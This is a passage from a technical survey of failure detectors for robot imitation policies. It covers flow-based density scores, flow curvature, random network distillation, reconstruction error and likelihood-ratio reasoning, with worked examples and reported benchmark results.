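| 1.5 | Inner edge of a cluster | 0.002 | 0.000003 | 0.0044 |
| 3 | Centre of a cluster | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 4.5 | Outer edge of a cluster | 3.2 | 10.3 | 0.0044 |

The midpoint gets the lowest possible failure score, although its density is about 33 million times smaller than at a cluster centre. The points 1.5 and 4.5 are equally far from a cluster centre and have the same density, yet 1.5 scores almost zero and 4.5 scores 10.3. The flow has to squeeze the empty gap between the clusters into a tiny interval around $z = 0$, and only the Jacobian term accounts for this.

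The Mahalanobis distance had the same problem on a task with a reaching phase and a placing phase. Adding dimensions does not remove it. If the successful embeddings are symmetric about a point, the exact flow maps that point to zero, even if none of them are near it.

A learned flow may behave differently in the gap, because training only weakly constrains the density in regions without data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, prove a general version of this for models trained by maximum likelihood. For any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar points, there is another density that has the same values on all the training data, and so the same training loss, but is arbitrarily high on the unfamiliar points. The proof keeps the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training points. These balls hold at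 most half of the probability, and the proof moves the rest onto the unfamiliar points. The architecture and training procedure determine which of these densities a flow learns.

### The one-step calculation

The example assumes that a program solves the differential equation from $s = 0$ to $s = 1$, as the main text of FAIL-Detect describes. The appendix gives a shorter calculation, with a single step from the start:

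$$\hat{Z} = O + f_\theta(O, 0)$$

At $s = 0$, the point on the line is $O$ itself, whatever the noise $Z$. If the training program draws the noise independently of the embedding, the average of $Z$ is zero and the network's best output is $-O$. A perfectly trained network therefore gives $\hat{Z} = 0$ for every embedding that can occur in a success, common or rare. The one-step score is thus the network's error in reproducing $-O$ and contains no information about density.

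Such an error can still be useful if it is small on successes and larger elsewhere. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a detector for tabular data on this principle in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*. They train a network to output $-x$ for normal data and use $\lVert f(x) + x \rVert$ as the anomaly score. Their detector had the best average rank among 45 methods on 47 datasets.

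It is less clear why this should work. Li and colleagues prove that anomalies score higher on average in a simplified setting, but the proof assumes that the network's output is wrong for anomalies. The target $-x$ is a very simple function, and a network that learned it exactly would give every input, including anomalies, a score of zero. The method seems to depend on networks learning this function well only near their training data. That makes one-step logpZO more like random network distillation, which also uses a network's error on a target learned from successes, than a density model.

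Li and colleagues also show that if the network's output changes at most $L$ times as fast as its input, then moving an embedding by a distance $\delta$ changes the score by at most $(L+1)\delta$. For a robot, this limits the effect of slight camera noise, but it also means that a failure that hardly moves the embedding hardly changes the score.

Some detectors solve the whole equation. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) integrates a flow from the observed image embedding back to noise, then takes the squared norm of the result. The flow also takes earlier images and the robot's commands as input.

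### When a low score is abnormal

With the full equation, a very low logpZO can be as unusual as a very high one. In 64 dimensions, $\lVert Z\rVert^2$ is the sum of 64 squared standard normal numbers, with mean 64 and standard deviation $\sqrt{128} \approx 11$, so fewer than one success in a thousand would score below 30. The noise density is highest at $Z = 0$, about 80 trillion ($e^{32}$) times its value at a squared norm of 64, but almost no samples land near zero because there is so little volume there. Statisticians call the region where nearly all samples land the typical set.

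Averages of successful embeddings fall in this region's hollow centre. If the embeddings themselves were standard normal, the average of 100 of them would have a squared norm of about 0.64. An encoder might produce an embedding close to such an average when an image is blurred or blank, so an alarm that triggers only on high scores would miss a broken camera.

One remedy is to use $\big|\lVert Z\rVert^2 - d\big|$, which is large when the squared norm is far above or far below its typical value $d$. This score can still miss embeddings that fall between clusters. Suppose that the two clusters differ in one coordinate and that the other 63 are standard normal noise. An embedding halfway between the clusters then has a squared norm of about 63, close to the typical value of 64.

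Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a more general typicality test, which checks whether a group of inputs has the likelihoods expected of the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the test cannot detect unfamiliar data with the same distribution of likelihoods as familiar data. On a robot, the group could be the steps of a rollout, but neighbouring steps are so similar that they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent inputs.

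The typical-set argument does not apply to the one-step calculation, where the ideal value for a success is zero. An engineer who is unsure which score a program computes can check the average score on held-out successes, which should be near $d$ for a well-fitted full flow and near zero for a single step.

### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

A flow that keeps the Jacobian term can still be a poor detector. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that flows trained on images often assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to their training images. For example, a flow trained on pictures of clothing gives handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing.

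Kirichenko and colleagues traced this to what coupling layers learn from pixels. A large scale $s$ raises the likelihood, but it also lengthens the noise vector unless the shift $t$ first cancels most of the pixel's value. The layer therefore has to predict half of the pixels from the other half. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so copying a neighbour predicts a pixel well in almost any image. Images with large plain areas are the easiest to predict and get the highest likelihoods, whatever they show. In their tests, flows gave photographs of house numbers the highest likelihood whether they were trained on those photographs, on celebrity faces or on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles.

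They then used an image classifier to turn each image in the same three datasets into an embedding of 1,792 numbers, and fitted flows to these embeddings. Each flow now assigned the highest average likelihood to data from the dataset it was trained on. The ROC-AUC was close to 100% for the flows trained on faces and on house numbers, but the flow trained on CIFAR-10 reached only 73% when distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers. The smaller number of dimensions cannot be the main reason for the improvement, because the original images had only 3,072 values.

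Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, tested this on a larger scale, with the last-layer features of classifiers trained on ImageNet. The next table gives the ROC-AUC for distinguishing ImageNet pictures from those in four other collections, using a ResNet50 classifier. ReAct, a rival method, clips the largest activations and then scores the classifier's outputs.

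| Unfamiliar images | Flow on raw features | Flow on features scaled to length one | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 50% | 82% | 96% |
| SUN (scenes) | 60% | 79% | 94% |
| Places (scenes) | 59% | 72% | 92% |

The flow was better than ReAct at recognising textures as unfamiliar, but clearly worse on the other three collections. Textures look very different from most ImageNet pictures. Fitting embeddings thus removes much of the problem with fitting pixels when the unfamiliar data are very different from the familiar data, but less of it when they are similar. This limits its use for robots, because in many failures the arm, the table and the objects are all familiar, and one object is a few centimetres from where it should be.

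Scaling the features also has a large effect. On iNaturalist, the flow on raw features did no better than guessing. Cook and colleagues explain that the length of a feature vector mostly reflects the classifier's confidence, so a perfect picture of a cat can get a low likelihood because its feature vector is unusually long. Such effects are to be expected mathematically, because density depends on the coordinates. In the example with two clusters, the midpoint has a very low density in terms of $x$ and the highest density in terms of $z$, although $x$ and $z$ can be computed exactly from each other. Low density thus depends partly on how an engineer chose to scale and transform the embedding.

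Longer training made the detector worse. For a flow on CIFAR-10 features, the ROC-AUC against house numbers fell from 96% after the first training pass to 84% after the thousandth. The likelihood of the unfamiliar images also rose during training, and the ROC-AUC began falling well before the loss on held-out familiar data would show overfitting. Cook and colleagues therefore trained every flow for a single pass. Xu and colleagues trained theirs for 500 passes in simulation and 2,000 on the real robots. Their training loss was different, so their detector may not decline in the same way, but it seems worth checking the number of passes on a few known failures before relying on the score.

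The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of flow. Three flow architectures gave ROC-AUCs of 92 to 97% against house numbers. Across 80 ImageNet classifiers, the flow did better on textures when a classifier's features formed tight clusters for each class (a correlation of 0.72). A classifier's accuracy was almost unrelated to how tight its clusters were.

### Curvature of the flow

A failure score can also use how much the flow's path bends, instead of the density or the endpoint. Xu and colleagues tested this with consistency flow matching, a variant that trains the flow to run from data to noise in straight lines. Their score is the variance of the flow along the path. Successful embeddings should follow nearly straight paths, and a strongly curved path suggests an embedding unlike the training data.

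Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, apply the idea to the flow that a VLA already has, the one in its action head. This makes it an action-based score, but one that needs no fitting and no extra samples. Here $s = 0$ is noise and $s = 1$ is the action chunk $a$, and the ideal velocity is

$$v(x, s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a \mid x_s = x] - x}{1 - s}$$

The velocity always points from the current state to the average of the action chunks that are still possible. If the observation allows only one chunk, this target never moves and the path is a straight line at constant speed. If the policy could go left or right around an obstacle, the target starts in the middle and shifts to one side as the noise resolves, which bends the path. The score, called accel, adds up the changes in velocity over the first $p$ steps and divides by the average speed:

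$$\text{accel}_p = \frac{p\sum_{t=1}^{p-1}\lVert v_t - v_{t-1}\rVert}{\sum_{t=0}^{p-1}\lVert v_t\rVert}$$

For two steps with velocities $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, the speed stays at 1 but the direction turns by 37 degrees, and accel is 0.63. Near the end of the path, the factor $1/(1-s)$ magnifies small errors in the network, so Rao and colleagues leave out the last step when they use the score to detect failures.

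They compared accel with the spread of repeatedly sampled action chunks, a measure of uncertainty that takes more computation. Over 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation for the full path ranged from 0.38 to 0.83. They then tested failure detection with four VLAs on two simulated benchmarks, with thresholds set for 10% false alarms. On average, accel detected 66% of failures and logpZO detected 41%. The results for logpZO ranged from 21% to 65%.

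The low figure for logpZO doesn't necessarily contradict its good results in FAIL-Detect. Rao and colleagues fitted it on only 32 successful rollouts, to reflect how much data would realistically be available in deployment. One of their benchmarks has 18 tasks, so if the rollouts came from the whole benchmark, each task had fewer than two on average. In FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues fitted a separate flow for each task, using all of its demonstrations. A density model probably needs more than 32 rollouts to cover many tasks at once.

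Curvature misses some failures. In one simulated kitchen, the policy was instructed to turn off one burner but turned on another. It had misinterpreted the instruction but was not uncertain about the movement, so accel stayed low. The score also missed failures caused by very small errors, such as a finger just missing a microwave button. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) presents a related method that uses an ensemble of up to four policies and measures how much their velocities differ along the path of the policy in control.

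### A flow that knows the task and the robot's state

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, return to a classical normalizing flow and keep the Jacobian term. Their robot-conditioned normalizing flow does not read the policy's embeddings. A segmentation model, SAM2, outlines the relevant objects in the camera video, and the flow models how points on those objects move over a short window. Its coupling layers also receive the robot's joint, gripper and hand positions, together with a vector for the task. The failure score is the negative log-density,

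$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - \mu_{\text{task}}\rVert^2 - \sum_{i}\log\left|\det \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial y_{i-1}}\right| + \text{const}$$

where $y_{i-1}$ is the input to layer $i$. Each task has its own centre $\mu_{\text{task}}$ in the noise space, and the centres are spread as evenly as possible over a sphere. A movement that suits one task can therefore score badly under another.

Zhou and colleagues trained the flow on 50 successful demonstrations for each of ten LIBERO tasks. To test it, they introduced three types of fault into simulated runs: the gripper stayed open when it should have closed, the object slipped from the gripper, or the robot carried a book to the wrong compartment of a desk organiser. They labelled every moment after the fault as abnormal and every earlier moment as normal, so the ROC-AUC in this table is calculated over individual moments rather than whole rollouts.

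| Detector | Gripper stays open | Object slips | Wrong compartment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-NF | 93% | 92% | 97% | 93% |
| RC-NF without the task vector | 88% | 87% | 81% | 86% |
| RC-NF without the robot's state | 63% | 74% | 89% | 72% |
| FAIL-Detect's flow | 79% | 67% | 66% | 72% |
| GPT-5, asked once per second | 91% | 89% | 49% | 85% |

RC-NF was the best detector for all three faults. The wrong-compartment fault is especially informative because the robot moves smoothly and the scene looks ordinary. GPT-5 did no better than guessing on it, and removing the task vector lowered RC-NF's performance more on this fault than on the other two. Without the robot's state, RC-NF had trouble detecting the open-gripper fault, since an untouched object looks normal unless one knows that the gripper should be holding it.

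RC-NF differs from FAIL-Detect in its input, architecture and information about the task, as well as in the Jacobian term. The experiment did not vary the Jacobian term separately, so the gain over FAIL-Detect cannot be credited to it. The results without the task vector and the robot's state suggest that this extra information accounts for much of the gain.

RC-NF responded within 100 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, but it needs a separate step to identify the objects it should track. On the real robot, a vision-language model drew a box around them in the first frame. A detector that uses the policy's embeddings doesn't need this step, and it can also respond when the policy's encoder represents a scene incorrectly, even if the objects are moving normally.

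## Random network distillation and reconstruction error

Random network distillation (RND) scores an embedding by a neural network's error on an artificial prediction task. An engineer trains the network only on embeddings from successful rollouts, so a large error at runtime suggests that the embedding is unlike those in the training set. Reconstruction error works the same way, except that the network learns to reproduce its input. Both are one-class scores, and neither requires a density estimate or a store of reference embeddings.

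### The target and the predictor

RND uses two networks. The target network $g$ has random weights that never change, and it turns an embedding $e$ into a vector of $m$ arbitrary numbers. The predictor network $f_\theta$ starts from other random weights, and training adjusts them to match the target's output on successful embeddings:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \text{successes}}\,\lVert f_\theta(e) - g(e)\rVert^2$$

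At runtime, both networks process each new embedding, and the failure score is the distance between their outputs, $s(e) = \lVert f_\theta(e) - g(e)\rVert$. Some versions use the squared distance, which ranks embeddings the same way.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are so rare that random play hardly ever finds one. The researchers therefore gave the program a bonus equal to the predictor's error, which is high on unfamiliar screens. With this bonus as its only reward, the program consistently found more than half of the game's rooms.

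Earlier bonuses used the error in predicting the next screen. That error stays high wherever the next screen is random, so a program can get stuck in front of a television showing static. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar training examples, a random target, a network that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and incomplete training. Only the first indicates novelty. RND avoids random targets because its target is a fixed function, and it avoids a lack of capacity if the predictor's architecture can represent that function. Incomplete training can still raise the error.

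They also tested the idea on handwritten digits. Each training set was the same size and contained mostly zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The predictor's error on new images of that digit fell steadily as its number of training examples rose. Ordinary gradient training did not find a predictor that matched the target on every input, although one exists, since a copy of the target would do. This partly answers the objection that a good enough predictor would match the target everywhere and so detect nothing.

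In a game, the predictor keeps training on whatever the program encounters. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes two serious drawbacks of RND there: the bonus eventually disappears as the predictor adapts, and the result depends on whether the random network is initialised suitably. On a robot, training normally ends before deployment, so a repeated failure keeps its high score, but the result still depends on the initialisation.

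The scale of the inputs matters too, because the target's weights cannot adjust to it. If one coordinate of the embedding varies a hundred times less than the others, the target's output hardly depends on that coordinate. Burda and colleagues subtract each input's mean, divide by its standard deviation and clip the result to between $-5$ and 5. The clipping also limits the score, since a value 50 standard deviations above the mean is reduced to the same input as one 5 above.

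### A linear example

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and the target is a linear function with weights $(1, 2)$, so $g(e) = e_1 + 2e_2$. All the embeddings from successful runs lie on the first axis, between $-1$ and $1$. The predictor is also linear and starts with weights $(0, 0)$. Training moves its first weight to $1$. The second weight stays at $0$ because $e_2$ is $0$ in every training example, so that weight does not affect the loss.

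The trained predictor has weights $(1, 0)$, so its error is $2|e_2|$. At $(0, 1)$ the target gives 2 and the predictor gives 0, so the error is 2. At $(5, 0)$ both give 5, so the error is 0, although 5 is far outside the training range. If the training points are spread evenly, $(5, 0)$ is almost nine standard deviations from their mean, and a Mahalanobis distance or a nearest-neighbour distance would flag it.

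RND therefore flags an embedding only if the predictor has not learned to match the target there. Real targets are nonlinear, and a predictor that matches one over a narrow range usually diverges from it outside that range. The example still shows that the error need not grow with distance from the successes.

The error in this example also depends on chance. With target weights of $(1, 0.1)$, the error at $(0, 1)$ would be only 0.1. With the original target, a predictor whose second weight happened to start at 2 would have no error anywhere. Practical versions of RND use many outputs, each with its own random weights, so that a direction that barely affects one output is likely to affect others.

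### What the error measures

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. In *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues (2020) estimate it from the error in fitting random functions. They prove that the estimate never falls below the uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm and converges to zero as data accumulate.

Such a bound follows from treating the target as a random draw from a prior distribution over functions, with its values known only on the training data. At a new point, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is the Bayesian posterior mean, and its expected squared error is the posterior variance. A predictor trained on the same data can't do better on average, so its expected squared error is at least the posterior variance.

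In the linear example, let the target's second weight be a standard normal random number. The training data contain no information about it, so the posterior variance at $(0, 1)$ is 1. A predictor whose second weight starts at 0 has an expected squared error of 1. If its second weight instead starts at another standard normal random number, the expected squared error is 2.

The bound holds only on average over random targets, and the error for a single target can fall far below it, as it did with the weight of 0.1. The argument also assumes that the prior suits the problem and that the posterior variance is the same for the random target as for the function of interest. The second assumption holds for Gaussian processes, a family of distributions over functions in which the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie, but not in general.

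A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and the variance of their outputs is a common measure of uncertainty. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for infinitely wide networks, this variance has the same distribution as half of RND's squared error, averaged over RND's outputs. RND with $K$ outputs corresponds to an ensemble of $K+1$ networks. This matches the linear example, where networks that start from standard normal weights have an output variance of 1 at $(0, 1)$, half of RND's squared error of 2.

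Their result also gives how much the error varies by chance. The squared error averaged over $K$ outputs follows a scaled chi-squared distribution, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/K}$ times its mean, which is 141% of the mean for one output and about 6% for 512.

The proof assumes that the networks are trained to convergence and that the target, the predictor and the ensemble's networks share the same architecture. It also relies on the networks being infinitely wide, so that their hidden layers keep essentially the features they started with. Zanger and colleagues leave open what happens in networks of ordinary width, which learn new features. In a small test with two-layer networks and ten training points, the gap between the two measures shrank sharply as the networks grew wider.

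Even where the equivalence holds, the ensemble consists of generic networks trained on the successful embeddings, not copies of the policy. The error therefore measures how well the successful embeddings cover a given embedding, rather than how likely the policy's next action is to be wrong.

### RND-OE: the score in FIPER

Römer and colleagues use RND in FIPER, a failure predictor that raises an alarm only when an embedding score and an action-based score both exceed their thresholds. The embedding score is called RND-OE, for "observation embedding". Both of its networks receive the output of the policy's image encoder, whose weights stay fixed.

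The target has four fully connected layers, with 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 units before the output. The predictor has two more layers, with 2,048 and 1,024 units, between the 4,096-unit layer and the output. Römer and colleagues made it larger so that it could fit the target well on successful data. Zanger and colleagues' proof uses identical architectures, so the equivalence with an ensemble does not strictly apply here.

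They also tried RND on the raw camera images, but it performed significantly worse than RND on embeddings. They explain that the encoder, which learned together with the policy, filters out visual details that don't affect the robot's actions. This also reduces how much data the predictor needs. On PushChair, a real-world task in which a robot pushes a chair under a table, they used only 10 successful rollouts. Rollouts on this task average 8 policy calls, so the predictor, which has about 21 million weights, had roughly 80 embeddings to learn from.

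With so few examples, the random weights had a large effect on the results. Across five random seeds, the standard deviation of RND-OE's balanced accuracy was 14 percentage points on PushChair, compared with one to six points on the other four tasks. The false-alarm rate on PushChair averaged 39%, with a standard deviation of 30 points. An engineer with little data could train several pairs of networks and average their scores.

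Römer and colleagues trained RND-OE on the same successful rollouts they used to set its threshold. They note that the guarantee on false alarms strictly requires separate sets, but report that sharing the data worked well. As with nearest neighbours, the score may be lower on training rollouts than on new successes, which would make the threshold too low.

### Summing over a window

A policy can often recover from one unfamiliar observation, but several in a row are more likely to lead to errors that build up. FIPER therefore sums the score over the last $w$ policy calls:

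$$\eta_t = \sum_{k=0}^{w-1} s(e_{t-k})$$

where $t$ counts policy calls, and the sum has fewer terms at the start of a rollout. Suppose the score is normally 1 and jumps to 4 for a single call. A single-step score quadruples, but a sum over ten calls rises only from 10 to 13. If the score instead stays at 2, the sum doubles too, though it takes ten calls to do so.

Römer and colleagues compared windows against single-step scores on three simulated and two real tasks, using a threshold that varied over the rollout. Single-step scores flagged most of the successful rollouts as failures. Using a window greatly reduced these false alarms and raised overall accuracy, while delaying alarms only slightly.

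However, the advantage depends on the threshold. The researchers also searched for each method's best combination of window length, from 1 to 50, and threshold type, ranking combinations by a version of balanced accuracy that gives more credit to earlier detections. RND-OE on its own did best with a window of 1 and a constant threshold. This is likely because a constant threshold is based on the highest score in each calibration rollout, so it already allows for isolated jumps. A threshold fitted separately to each time step doesn't allow for these jumps, and a long rollout gives it many chances to raise a false alarm.

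For the full FIPER method, the best windows for the two scores were 25 and 50 calls. The longest PushChair rollout has 22 calls, so both windows cover every rollout on that task in full. The sum then equals a cumulative score, which Römer and colleagues criticise elsewhere for detecting failed rollouts mainly by their greater length.

### Including the actions

Xu and colleagues apply RND to pairs of an embedding and an action chunk, and train it on the policy's demonstrations. Both networks have the same kind of architecture as the policy, with the action chunk as the main input and the embedding as a condition. A familiar scene can therefore get a high score if the policy plans a movement that did not occur in such a scene during training, but one cannot tell from the score alone whether the scene, the action or the combination was unfamiliar.

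In the simulated tests, this version of RND ranked second of nine scores, behind logpZO. It was in the top three in 10 of 16 accuracy comparisons and came first in two. It was slower to raise alarms, with a top-three detection time in three of eight settings, compared with seven for logpZO. On the real robots, it was in the top three in 8 of 12 accuracy comparisons but never first.

RND can also use actions alone. ReDiffuser, a 2024 method by He and colleagues, used it to choose the most reliable of several plans generated by a diffusion model. Römer and colleagues adapted this to action chunks as a baseline called RND-A. An action-only score can detect a movement unlike any in the successful rollouts, but not an ordinary movement at the wrong moment, such as lifting an empty gripper. On average, RND-A detected 43% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 20%, while RND-OE detected 89% with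 a false-alarm rate of 55%.

These results do not show which input is best. Xu and colleagues used different tasks, architectures and training data from Römer and colleagues, and neither group compared the paired version with one that used only embeddings.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input $x$ into a shorter code and then rebuilds the input from the code as $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$ on data from successful runs, and the same error is the failure score at runtime. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, and an extra penalty keeps this distribution close to a fixed one, which limits how much information about the input the code can carry.

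Robotics researchers used such scores before they turned to the embeddings of generative policies. In an early example, Richter and Roy (2017) used an autoencoder to detect novelty for safe visual navigation. *Error-Aware Imitation Learning from Teleoperation Data for Mobile Manipulation* (Wong, Tung and colleagues, 2021) uses a conditional VAE. During training, the VAE's encoder receives the current state and the state $H$ steps later, and its decoder rebuilds the later state from the code and the current state.

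A running robot does not have the later state yet, so the program keeps the last $H$ states in memory, treats the oldest as "current", and measures how well the VAE reconstructs the present one. The score can therefore be high when each state is familiar but the change from one to the other is not. No score is available during the first $H$ steps.

Reconstruction error can miss unusual inputs because an autoencoder can rebuild inputs unlike any in its training data. An optimal linear autoencoder, like PCA, keeps the directions in which the training data vary most, and its error is the squared distance to the space those directions span. If the successful embeddings have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and variances of 4 and 0.25, an autoencoder with a one-number code keeps the first coordinate and replaces the second with 0. The point $(0, 1.5)$ then has an error of 2.25, while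 $(3, 0)$ and $(300, 0)$ both have an error of 0, even though $(300, 0)$ is far from the training data. With a two-number code, the autoencoder can copy every input exactly, so the error is 0 everywhere.

With a code of one number, the reconstruction error depends only on the coordinate that PCA-kmeans discards, so the two scores complement each other.

A nonlinear autoencoder has a similar problem with images. Edges, plain surfaces and shadows look much the same in familiar and unfamiliar scenes, so a network trained to encode them can often reconstruct a new arrangement of them. The one-step version of logpZO carries the same risk. RND trains its predictor to match an arbitrary function, which the predictor is less likely to match by accident on inputs far from the training data.

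Averaging reconstruction error over pixels also gives little weight to small objects. In an image of 96 by 96 pixels, an object of 10 by 10 pixels covers about 1% of the area. If it is in the wrong place and adds 0.5 to the squared error of each of 100 pixels, the average error rises by about 0.005. A change in lighting that adds 0.01 to the squared error of every pixel raises the average by nearly twice as much, even if the policy handles the change well.

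Most detectors from 2025 and 2026 use the policy's embeddings and replace reconstruction with a distance, a flow or RND. There are good arguments for this change. However, neither the nine scores in Xu and colleagues' comparison nor Römer and colleagues' baselines included a reconstruction error, so these experiments do not measure how much the change helped.

### Network size and training length

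For RND, the effect of longer training can be worked out in the linear case. Let the successful embeddings have mean zero and variance $\lambda_i$ along axis $i$. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the gap between the predictor's weight and the target's weight on that axis shrinks over training time $\tau$ as

$$\delta_i(\tau) = e^{-\lambda_i \tau}\,\delta_i(0)$$

With variances of 4 and 0.25, the remaining gaps are:

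| Training time $\tau$ | First axis (variance 4) | Second axis (variance 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 78% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 8.2% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 0.7% |

After short training, the score, much like the Mahalanobis distance, responds mostly to the second axis, where successes vary little. After long training, the predictor matches the target everywhere, so the score no longer detects anything.

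Wide nonlinear networks behave differently because they have far more adjustable weights than there are training embeddings, so the data do not determine the predictor's output elsewhere. In Zanger and colleagues' analysis, some error remains away from the training data no matter how long the predictor is trained. A larger RND network may therefore tolerate long training better than a small one. For an autoencoder, a larger code has the opposite effect, because it makes copying easier. If the code is too small, though, the error is high on successes too.

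The robot experiments provide only indirect evidence about these choices. Xu and colleagues warn that such one-class methods can be sensitive to the network's design. In simulation, they used an RND network a quarter of the policy's size and trained it for 200 passes through the data. On the real robots, they used a network as large as the policy and 2,000 passes. They enlarged the network to improve performance but did not separate the effects of network size and longer training. Römer and colleagues used one architecture and 250 passes for all five tasks.

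An engineer can't choose between such settings using only the error on held-out successes, because a predictor that matched the target on every input would have the lowest error but couldn't detect failures. As with flows, the engineer also needs at least a few failed or deliberately altered rollouts to check that the error still rises on them.

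## Why novelty and failure come apart

A one-class score measures how unusual an embedding is, but an operator wants to know whether the robot will fail. The two often go together, because a policy tends to do worse on scenes unlike its demonstrations. But some policies cope well with a new scene, and any policy can fail in an ordinary one. This gives four cases:

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
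| **Familiar conditions** | The robot folds a towel that lies as it did in the demonstrations | The gripper misses or drops the object, or the arm freezes in a common pose |
| **Unfamiliar conditions** | The robot wipes up a spill with a towel of a new colour, or finishes the task after a bump moves the camera | The towel starts out crumpled, with an unfamiliar object beside it, and the first fold goes wrong |

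Success in unfamiliar conditions, or benign novelty, causes false alarms. Failure in familiar conditions can go undetected.

"Familiar" here describes only the conditions in which a rollout starts. If the gripper drops an object halfway through, the camera may show a scene that never occurs in a successful rollout, and a one-class score can rise sharply. A missed grasp changes the scene less, so it is harder to detect. If the arm freezes in a common pose, each image looks normal on its own. The failure shows only in how long the pose lasts, which a score computed from one image cannot measure.

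### The likelihood ratio

The best score for a decision based on one embedding $e$ compares how common that embedding is in failed and in successful rollouts:

$$\Lambda(e) = \frac{p(e \mid \text{failure})}{p(e \mid \text{success})}$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, raising an alarm when $\Lambda(e)$ exceeds a threshold detects at least as many failures as any other rule with the same false-alarm rate. Flagging a small region of embedding space adds the region's share of successes to the false-alarm rate and its share of failures to the detection rate. To detect the most failures at a fixed false-alarm rate, a rule should therefore first flag the regions with the most failures per success, which are the regions where $\Lambda$ is highest.

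A one-class score uses only $p(e \mid \text{success})$, the denominator of $\Lambda$. Even a perfect density model of the successes can rank embeddings only by $1/p(e \mid \text{success})$. This ranking is certain to match the ranking by $\Lambda$ if failures are equally dense everywhere in embedding space. Otherwise, whether the two rankings match depends on the shapes of the success and failure distributions.

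Suppose the embedding is a single number, successes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and failures have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.2. This could happen if a failing arm stops in the middle of its usual range. The ratio is then

$$\Lambda(e) = 5\,e^{-12e^2}$$

where the first $e$ on the right is the base of the natural logarithm. The ratio is 5 at the centre and falls below 1 at a distance of 0.37. The distance from the mean ranks embeddings in exactly the opposite order. Its ROC-AUC is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(0.2) \approx 0.13$, and that of the likelihood ratio is 0.87. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the likelihood ratio detects 47% of failures and the distance detects practically none.

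Changing only the standard deviation of the failures gives these ROC-AUCs:

| Standard deviation of failures | Distance from the mean | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

When failures vary more than successes, the distance is as good as the best test, even though the failures are not equally dense everywhere. This may be why one-class scores often work, since a robot can usually fail in more ways than it can succeed.

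Reversing the sign of the distance would fix the first row but would not help with a mixture of failures. If half the failures stay near the centre and the other half lie around 4, far outside the successes, the ROC-AUC is about 0.56 for the distance, 0.44 for the reversed distance, and 0.94 for the likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio also avoids a problem with the flow models, whose densities changed when the embedding was rescaled. An invertible change of coordinates multiplies both densities in the ratio by the same factor, which cancels.

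The numerator is hard to estimate because it requires failed rollouts, which probes use. But even with failures in the dataset, a new towel colour may produce embeddings that occur in neither the successful nor the failed rollouts. Both densities are then close to zero, and the data do not determine their ratio.

### Four groups of rollouts

Römer and colleagues tested how well several scores distinguish failure from novelty. They created unfamiliar versions of their five tasks by changing block sizes, target positions, the shape of a T-shaped object, a chair's starting position, or how a rope lay and bent. They sorted the rollouts by outcome and whether the conditions were familiar. A useful score should be higher for failures in familiar conditions than for successes in unfamiliar ones.

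FIPER's two scores, the embedding score RND-OE and an action-based score, both had this order when averaged and divided by their alarm thresholds. The gap between the two critical groups was larger for RND-OE than for PCA-kmeans or logpZO. The gap between failures and successes was generally smaller for action-based scores than for embedding scores.

However, a gap between average scores doesn't guarantee a good detector. PCA-kmeans gave failures a clearly higher average score than successes, but it also flagged 76% of successful rollouts. A success with a low average score can still trigger an alarm if it has one unusual moment.

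### Thresholds in changed conditions

Changed conditions can also make a threshold wrong while leaving the score useful. For example, a score might average 10 for successes and 12 for failures in familiar conditions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If a new towel colour adds 3 to every score, the averages become 13 and 15. The ROC-AUC is 92% within each condition. But a threshold of 11.3, which gives 10% false alarms in familiar conditions, flags 96% of successes with the new towel. A threshold of 14.3, set on those successes, would bring false alarms back to 10% and detect 76% of failures.

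In this example, successes with the new towel score higher than failures with the old one, which is the order Römer and colleagues wanted to avoid. If a test set contains equal numbers from each of the four groups, the ROC-AUC drops to 77%.

Xu and colleagues found this kind of threshold problem on real robots. They gave a green towel to a policy that had learned to clean up a spill with white and grey ones. For a second policy, which had learned to fold a red towel, they started with the towel crumpled, as it was in less than about 15% of the training data, and put a blue spatula next to it. For each task, they compared thresholds calibrated on successes in the changed conditions with thresholds calibrated only on successes in familiar conditions.

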